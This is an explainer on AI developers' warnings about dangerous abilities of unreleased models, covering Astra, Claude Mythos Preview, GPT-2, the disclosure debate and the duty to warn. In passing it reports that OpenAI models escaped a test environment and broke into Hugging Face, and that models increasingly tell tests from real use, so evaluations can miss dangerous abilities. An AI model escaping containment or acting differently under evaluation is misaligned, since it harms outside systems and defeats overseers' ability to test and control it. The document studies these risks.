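# Warnings by AI Developers About What Their Unreleased Models Can Do

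## What is a pre-release capability warning?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an AI model it had not yet released. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

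A pre-release capability warning, or capability warning for short, is a statement in which an AI developer tells others, before releasing a model, that the model can do something dangerous or that the developer expects a later model to be able to. The practice goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI declined to share the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews (Shevlane and Dafoe, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020).

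Most such warnings now concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability so far. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that a model can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. This breadth is a major reason for the warnings, because a model trained to write and reason about software also becomes better at breaking into it. Anthropic gave this explanation in *Project Glasswing* (2026) for the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and added that the same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws. An ability that serves both attack and defence, or both harmful and peaceful ends, is usually called dual use.

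The definition excludes many alarming statements about AI. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that the gap between AI power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The employees may be right, but their warnings don't count because they do not speak for their companies, and a developer's warning matters partly because the developer also controls the release. The definition also excludes general statements that AI could one day endanger humanity, unless the developer ties them to a specific model and ability.

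### Four kinds of warning

The simplest kind of warning is a report on a model that the developer has finished but not released. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. As evidence, it cited flaws the model had found over the preceding weeks. Software makers had already fixed some of them, so outsiders could check at least those.

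A forecast concerns a model that does not exist yet, or one that somebody else will build. In the same announcement, Anthropic forecast that such capabilities would spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Nobody can test a forecast on the day the developer makes it. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur within the stated time, and this forecast can hardly become a false alarm because Anthropic named no date.

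Threshold notices, such as the one about Astra, depend on a rule the developer wrote beforehand. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and limits on who has access. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies and found thresholds in nine of the policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level brings a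 meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, so the August notice could have been true even if Astra had turned out harmless. OpenAI made the stronger claim 25 days later, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. This meant that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. The weaker sort of notice may become more common for a reason largely unrelated to how dangerous the models are. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests can miss dangerous abilities and a clean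 result is less reassuring than it was.

Developers also warn governments and defenders privately. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it disclosed that it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and that many of its partner organisations had already worked with the model for several weeks. Private warnings are hard to study because outsiders learn of them only if someone involved discloses them. The kinds of warning can also overlap, as in Anthropic's announcement, which reported on a finished model, forecast the spread of its abilities and revealed an earlier private warning.

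### Warning and withholding

A warning is a statement about a model, separate from the decision to withhold it. Anthropic described the danger of Mythos Preview and also restricted access to chosen users, in this case companies and projects that maintain important software.

OpenAI warned about Astra but still planned to release it. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model at the Critical level that the company planned to release. Other developers had acted similarly in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards that year after they could not rule out in testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

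A developer can also withhold a model without announcing it, and outsiders will usually not know that the model exists. In mid-2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that one model with a key role in the breach was an unreleased system that OpenAI had not publicly named and had since deactivated. A model can therefore do harm without ever reaching a customer. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged this in November, and *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an IBTimes UK article, quotes the spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

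Developers usually give the details behind a warning in a system card, a document that reports a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. They normally publish the card together with the model, though Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview while holding the model back.

Restricted access works only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw them. A warning issued after such a release may still help defenders. OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, publishing weaker versions before stronger ones while watching for misuse.

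### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

OpenAI described that staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, and people still make the comparison. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, said the Mythos announcement was in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged.

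Many in the field now prefer the name coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which mediates such cases, describes the steps in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. A finder discovers a flaw in a program and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the program. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is and prepares a fix, usually a patch, and the finder confirms that the fix works. They then tell the public about the flaw and its fix, and users install the patch. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.

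Vendors are sometimes slow to fix flaws, so some finders set a deadline. The best-known policy is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws. The team gives vendors 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). If a fix reaches users in time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later. If not, it publishes them at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace when a patch is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days. By the team's own count in July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5 per cent of its reports. Before the team set deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the timing for over a decade; many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

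The deadline is a compromise in an older dispute. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws had armed the people who wrote Code Red, Nimda and other computer worms. He wrote that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names. He wanted researchers to report a flaw to the vendor first, and afterwards to publish what it affected and how to guard against it, but not how to exploit it. The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

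One critic, Bruce Schneier (2001), accused Microsoft in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* of leading an effort to restrict information about flaws. His economic argument, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, is that a flaw hurts a program's users much more than the company that sold it, so the company treats the flaw as a public relations problem. Companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details. They began making repairs only after researchers published everything, and Schneier argues that private reports still work only because researchers can threaten full publication.

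Culp also had evidence, since vendors had issued patches for the flaws behind the worms, some as much as a year in advance, and few users had installed them. The two men were describing different obstacles. Publishing a flaw presses reluctant vendors to write a patch, but does much less to get users to install it.

A recent variation on this practice resembles a capability warning. In July 2025 Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero announced that the team would tell the public about a flaw within roughly a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice would name the vendor, the product and the dates but give no technical details, making it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The purpose was to let companies that build on the faulty product prepare to pass the fix on to their users. An AI developer that issues a capability warning likewise discloses that a capability exists but withholds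 the means of using it. Schneier's history suggests that such a warning will be easy to dismiss, because vendors easily dismissed announcements that gave no details.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A person who finds a software flaw can report it to the developer, who can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the security field's preference for openness largely to this. Patches are often easy to write, take weeks, remove the flaw completely and spread through automatic updates. A warning about an AI capability has no single recipient who can fix the problem, because an attacker can use the capability against any bank, hospital or private person, and some of the weaknesses it exploits are ordinary habits. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The fraud relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which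 no vendor can patch.

CERT/CC cautions that telling the public about a problem without a specific remedy can give adversaries the advantage until a remedy arrives. People who find software flaws try to avoid that situation, but a developer issuing a capability warning will often be in it. Hacking models are a partial exception, because the software flaws they exploit can be patched, though patching them does not remove the model's ability to find more. Anthropic followed the ordinary process for particular flaws found by Mythos Preview, reporting them to the software's maintainers. For many that still lacked a fix, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

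Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They were considering papers, code and trained models, and a warning reveals far less than any of these. In their framework, a warning is useful only if it alerts defenders to a problem they had not already noticed.

Project Zero can hold vendors to its deadline because it is independent of them and will publish against their wishes. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is both finder and vendor. This happens in ordinary software too, and CERT/CC notes that one organisation often plays several roles. But outsiders can examine a program that is already on sale, while they can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. The developer therefore decides when to disclose the ability and how much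 evidence to show. It also decides which critical infrastructure gets the first chance at a defence, which Schneier on Security objected to in the Mythos case.

An AI developer made the model it is warning about, unlike a researcher who reports someone else's bug. The developer can therefore delay the model, add safeguards or shut it down, but the danger also begins before anyone outside the company hears of it. Eleven days after the Astra notice, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) about the risks of developing and testing such models internally, and said that the Hugging Face breach had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment during training.

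The last difficulty is that rivals may develop the same capability. Security researchers assume that others will find the same flaw, and Google Project Zero justifies its disclosure deadline partly by evidence that attackers regularly do. But a patch protects the users who install it no matter who else has found the flaw, while a developer's safeguards cover only its own model. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing the original in stages. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, public models, according to Schneier on Security.

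Holding a model back can be useful in itself, apart from the warning, even if another developer later releases something equivalent. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers who expect somebody else to publish anyway should ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt, because everyone can make the same argument. They add that potential attackers differ in skill, and that those who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. A delay may make little difference to a state with its own laboratories, but the less skilled group has to wait until another developer releases something equivalent. If that release has open weights, no developer can cut off their access afterwards.

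## Do developers have a duty to warn the public?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that developers have a duty to warn the public. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) quoted him as saying that the producers of the technology "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Two months later he told Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by Singju Post, "I feel obligated to warn about the risks", because the world could be so good if everything went right. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he connected his urgency with the death of his father in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 per cent to roughly 95 per cent within three or four years. He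 warns partly to protect the benefits of AI, and he gets angry when people call him a doomer.

In both interviews, however, he was speaking about jobs or about AI in general, and an executive's sense of obligation does not show that developers have a duty to warn. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a particular model, or expects one in the next, whether it owes anyone a warning depends on reasons that would apply to any company in its position.

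### Five premises

The main argument for a duty to warn has five premises:

1. The developer knows that its model can do something seriously dangerous.
2. Other people cannot easily find this out.
3. They could protect themselves if somebody told them.
4. Telling them costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
5. The developer helped to create the danger.

If all five are true, the developer ought to tell them. The first four are not specific to AI. They would also oblige a hiker who found a bridge washed out to flag down the next car. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer defended a general principle of this kind, that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so.

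The argument for a duty to warn starts from knowledge, because nobody can blame a company for keeping quiet about a danger it had no reason to suspect. But developers often have only suspicions, as OpenAI did when it first warned about Astra, and forecasts are even less certain. Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. A developer can still describe its evidence together with its doubts, just as a doctor who sees a suspicious shadow on a scan tells the patient before the biopsy.

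A harder problem is that if developers must warn only about dangers they know of, they can avoid the duty by not testing their models. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, sees the same risk in a related proposal to require AI companies to act when users reveal violent plans. A company could avoid that duty by not monitoring conversations, though she expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. A duty to warn about models would need to come with a duty to test them, so that careless developers do not have fewer obligations than careful ones.

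People who have worked at AI companies support the premise that others cannot easily find out what unreleased models can do. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 open letter from thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, says that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, although lawmakers have since passed statutes on AI reporting. The signatories did not trust all the companies to share it voluntarily, because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

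In the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the right belongs to employees. Hilton and colleagues asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other processes have failed. Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, which suggests that they took the threat of retaliation seriously. Employees would need this right less if developers reliably gave warnings themselves.

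Outsiders can sometimes discover the danger on their own. Work by the security company Aisle with smaller public models, for example, suggests that people without access to Mythos Preview could have learned a good part of what Anthropic announced, though they would have had to know where to look. The gap between what developers and outsiders know is usually widest before release and narrows once customers can try the model.

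Some institutions could protect themselves if warned, but most private people could not, at least against the worst dangers. A hospital's security staff can patch faster and watch their networks more closely if the warning comes early enough, while a person at home can do little besides install updates. A government could stock up on vaccines and protective equipment against a disease that somebody engineered with a model's help, but an individual could do almost nothing.

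Amodei sometimes has collective protection in mind. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, he wrote that people who take the risks seriously should persuade their fellow citizens that they "need to band together to protect themselves". He was discussing society-wide rules and the companies that oppose them. Voters can demand such rules even against dangers that none of them could avoid alone, but a warning about a model due for release next month will seldom produce a law in time.

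The cost of warning the public limits a developer's duty to do it, just as a bystander need not ruin himself to help a stranger. The commercial cost looks small for Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that the company's warnings had not stopped it from gaining customers, and that about 300,000 businesses used its models. The company was worth $183 billion at the time, and Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026) put its valuation at $380 billion by February 2026. This doesn't mean the warnings caused the growth. If they did help, as people who call them marketing suspect, then warning is good for business, which would strengthen the case for a duty but also give the public a reason to doubt the warnings.

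Other drawbacks of warning the public are easier to see. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation and called his comments "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Lawyers may also advise silence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them. A warning can also be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Criminals who learn that a model is good at a certain kind of attack know what to look for. This risk rises with the amount of detail, so it is a stronger objection to a precise public warning than to a general one.

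A developer's duty to warn also depends on its part in creating the danger. A motorist who spills oil on a road should accept more trouble and expense to warn other drivers than one who only notices the spill. The same reasoning would oblige a developer to warn the public even at considerable trouble and expense to itself. It applies best to the developer's own model. When Anthropic forecasts that other companies will soon have similar models, it is closer to the motorist who notices the spill, though its research and its competition with those companies may have hastened their work.

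### Honesty and a say in the risk

The five premises concern harm, so they don't support a duty to warn when a warning would prevent none. People who think developers should speak anyway can appeal to honesty. A patient with an incurable illness is still entitled to the truth about it, and a company that advertises its model's strengths gives a false impression if it conceals the model's dangerous capabilities.

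In a November 2025 interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. The history supports his description. A US federal judge ruled in 2006 that the large cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the health effects of smoking, and in 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers.

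Those companies had products on sale, and the victims were mostly their customers. An unreleased model has no customers, and perhaps no victims yet. The cigarette companies also publicly disputed evidence that their own scientists accepted. So the comparison is a strong argument against denying a known danger, but a weaker one for disclosing a suspected danger in an unreleased model. Amodei has accused his own industry of denial, saying in September 2026 that "for too long the industry lied to people" about AI having risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That accusation does not fit every developer, because Hilton and colleagues had noted two years earlier that AI companies acknowledged serious risks, including human extinction.

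A developer that presents a worrying test result as a certain catastrophe breaks the same duty of honesty as one that hides the result. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent voices on AI risk, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

The other ground for a duty to warn is that people have a claim to take part in decisions that put them at risk. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg reports that Amodei was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. In September 2026, Amodei told CBS News that it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would favour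 some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments.

One reason for developers to warn the public is that people cannot have a say in a risk they have not heard of. This reason applies even if individuals can do nothing to protect themselves, and it requires the company to tell the public or its representatives, as well as the engineers who repair software. But nobody has a veto over every risk that others impose, such as the risk from other people's driving, so the argument is plausible only for dangers that are large, new and hard to escape. To give people a say, the warning also has to come before the company has made all its decisions.

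### Makers of products and therapists

Existing law contains duties to warn that resemble this one. A company that sells a product must warn of foreseeable dangers when a reasonable warning would reduce them, and in many American states the duty continues after the sale. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the common law courts often follow, set out the conditions in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A reasonable seller would send a later warning if:

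- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- the warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This is very close to the moral argument, except that the duty comes from the sale rather than from the developer's part in creating the danger. An unreleased model, however, has not been sold. Ramakrishnan includes internal use and privately granted access among the limits on the scope of products liability, and a forecast about a later model does not concern an existing product. The audience also differs from that of a product label. A ladder's label is for the person climbing it, while a capability warning is mainly for people who will never use the model but whom somebody else may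 attack with it, and no company could list them all.

Negligence law requires reasonable care even when nothing has been sold, and Ramakrishnan prefers it as the main basis for holding AI developers liable. It might apply to a company whose unreleased model broke into another firm's computers. But courts usually award damages after harm has happened, and fear of paying them is one reason a developer might keep quiet. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments, or credibly neutral experts, urgently need powers to check beforehand that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

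The other precedent protects people who are not customers. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. As Lior recounts, the doctors notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect reasonably identifiable victims. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose such a duty, another 17 permit but do not require therapists to disclose threats, and four have neither rule.

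Like Poddar's doctors, a developer has special knowledge of a danger, some control over its source, and a habit of confidentiality that a duty to warn would override. But Poddar had named his victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The county released him and he killed a boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, since there was no identifiable victim, and it doubted that general warnings would have made people much safer. A developer with a dangerous model is in the county's position, but it would have to warn everyone with a computer.

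Lior would extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies, but to cover dangerous users rather than dangerous models. One of her cases is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which nine people died, including the attacker. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June but decided not to tell the authorities, because the conversations did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. Even in cases like this, Lior finds it unclear to whom a company would owe the duty, because users seldom name a target. Some courts since *Tarasoff* have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link between the danger and the victim. A developer warning about a model's general hacking ability cannot name the attacker or the target, so a duty to warn would probably fail the stricter test and might fail both.

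A developer that says nothing about an unreleased model therefore probably breaks neither rule, but it may still have a moral duty to warn. Courts keep legal duties narrow partly because they have to decide afterwards who could have sued, and a company can have a moral duty to the public that no individual could enforce in court.

### "Then do not build it"

Critics often answer a developer's warning by asking why the developer is building the model at all. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The same week, Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the warning and also that the companies were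 going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. These critics argue that anyone who believed such a warning would surely stop, so the developers either don't believe it or are behaving recklessly.

Amodei told CBS News that a complete ban would sacrifice medical cures, and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. He had earlier told Axios that nobody can stop the train by stepping in front of it, but that people can still steer it ten degrees. By September 2026 he also wanted development to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two spent making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He said Anthropic would nevertheless keep releasing more advanced models after testing each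 generation properly.

Amodei's argument that foreign rivals prevent a slowdown depends on how close those rivals are and whether they would slow down if the leaders did, which outsiders can hardly check. Any developer can make the same argument. In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs the competing laboratory Google DeepMind, discussed slowing down, and both cited "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they could not, according to Hindustan Times. When asked in September whether the United States should slow down if China would not, Amodei called it the toughest dilemma. He had no solution beyond trying for an agreement that he admitted might be impossible.

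Even if all these replies fail and Anthropic should not have built its models, it would still have to warn people about them, just as a driver who should not have been speeding must still sound the horn. The objection is a serious charge against the developer, but it adds a duty to stop without removing the duty to warn. The objection matters most for forecasts. Once a model exists, the developer cannot undo the decision to build it, and silence would only make things worse. But a developer that predicts danger from its next model can still decide not to build it, and owes the public an explanation if it goes ahead.

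### Shifting responsibility

A warning can also serve the company that gives it, because if an attack follows, the company can say that it had told everybody, including people who could have done nothing about it. Cigarettes are a precedent. American packets have carried health warnings since 1966, and companies facing lawsuits argued that smokers had known and accepted the risk. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law barred many claims that the companies should have given fuller warnings. Unlike a smoker, who could at least decide not to smoke, a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attack has made no comparable choice.

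A warning should never count as a substitute for safeguards, and Amodei now seems to accept this. Goel reports in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* that by June 2026 he was arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough. He proposed mandatory tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and wanted governments to be able to block or delay unsafe ones. Until a government has such powers, though, the developer remains almost the only party that can make its model safer, even if it has urged the public to act.

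Public warnings sometimes reach influential people. After the Anthropic employees spoke out in September, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister, wrote a letter calling for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He knew that some regarded the warnings as hype before a stock market flotation. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The letter may not lead to a treaty, but Jones might not have written it if the employees had instead briefed officials in private.

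### Distraction from present harm

Some critics think that talk of future danger draws attention from harm that AI is already doing. An essay in the science magazine Undark suggested that one reason developers point to hypothetical threats is that this demands far less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, objects that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on problems with current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

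Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harm AI does now. In three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Participants worried much more about present problems, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harm.

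This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at one danger at a time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the result shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read some headlines. A legislature has a limited number of sitting days and a company has a limited number of safety researchers, so either might still neglect one problem for another. Khlaaf's complaint is about how Anthropic directs its effort, which the experiments did not measure.

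Many capability warnings also fit poorly into the contrast between distant catastrophe and present harm, because they concern models that already exist. A hospital has the same reasons to prepare for a finished model that can break into its network as for the criminals attacking it now.

### Who is owed the warning?

Developers have a duty to warn both the people who can act on the warning and the public, but the two groups need different information. Those who can help prevent harm, such as software maintainers, hospitals, health agencies and governments, need enough detail to prepare. The public needs to know that the ability exists, how sure the developer is of it, and what the developer plans to do, because developers should be honest and people have a claim to a say in serious risks.

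If early publicity would help attackers more than defenders, developers should first warn the people able to act. Hilton and colleagues accepted a similar order for employees, who would take their concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body if an adequate process existed, and would remain free to go public if it did not. But a private briefing that never becomes public does not meet the obligation to the public, however well officials use it. The case for a duty to warn is strongest when the developer has demonstrated a dangerous ability in tests of a finished model. It is weaker for a forecast about another company's model, which the developer cannot examine. The developer may then have little more to offer than an honest opinion, and should present it as one.

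## What have developers warned of, and what happened afterwards?

Developers have issued enough warnings since 2019 for outsiders to compare some of them with later events. The comparison is easy only when the developer named a model, a danger and a date, which few did. It is especially hard when the developer also withheld the model, because nobody can tell whether the danger was imaginary or withholding the model prevented it. GPT-2 is an unusually clear case because OpenAI eventually released the full model and outsiders could see how people used it.

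### GPT-2

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could write a news story that stayed on topic for several paragraphs. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it warned that people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

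When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", it wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes to the company, came from newspaper headlines. As evidence, OpenAI offered samples of the model's writing and scores on language tests. These showed that the model wrote fluently, but not that a lack of fluent text had been limiting propagandists and fraudsters.

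In May OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Between stages, it shared larger versions with research partners. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the approach as a prototype for responsible norms.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), which OpenAI published in August and updated in November, reported some findings that supported the original fear. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's software for detecting GPT-2's text was right about 95 per cent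 of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself. But the version released in August had scored 6.72 in the credibility survey, so withholding the full model gave very little extra protection.

The researchers found no strong evidence of misuse. They monitored public forums and saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no one doing it. This monitoring would have missed government propagandists, careful spammers, and fake reviews that fooled their readers. The months after November are better evidence, because anyone could then download the full model and the feared flood of fake text did not come. The model probably still needed too much human selection and correction to be worth using for people who could already hire cheap writers.

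Many researchers had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, since other groups could not check results from a model they did not have. Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that society had coped with Photoshop because everybody knew that people could fake pictures, and would cope with fake text the same way. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because the work was "very easily replicable", though she added that it might set a useful precedent. The two students at Brown University did replicate the work that August, with computing time worth about $50,000.

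Concern about misuse continued after GPT-2. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that people were using AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail, though systematic data on how often this happens remain limited. They also reported that in experiments, AI-written content could influence readers as much as human writing. OpenAI's warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2, but closer to right about models developed several years later.

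### A voice cloner

The Decoder reports that the industry afterwards stopped withholding models and released them with safeguards instead. OpenAI made an exception in March 2024 for Voice Engine, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access to only a few partners, including an educational software company and a hospital group working with patients who had lost their speech. It warned publicly that imitating voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year, and advised banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

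The misuse OpenAI warned about had already begun. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers. Voice Engine is very unlikely to have been responsible for either, since OpenAI had still not made it generally available when TechCrunch asked about it in March 2025. Other companies were selling similar products, and Consumer Reports found that month that four of the six it examined had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed to have their voice copied.

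OpenAI withheld its voice-cloning tool from the public while similar tools spread. Its advice to banks was useful regardless of who made the tools, but some banks did not follow it. In July 2025, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints.

### Biological weapons

On 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI forecast faster drug and vaccine discovery. It also warned that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level for biology in its safety policy. According to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, the company was worried because such abilities can be used for harm as well as good.

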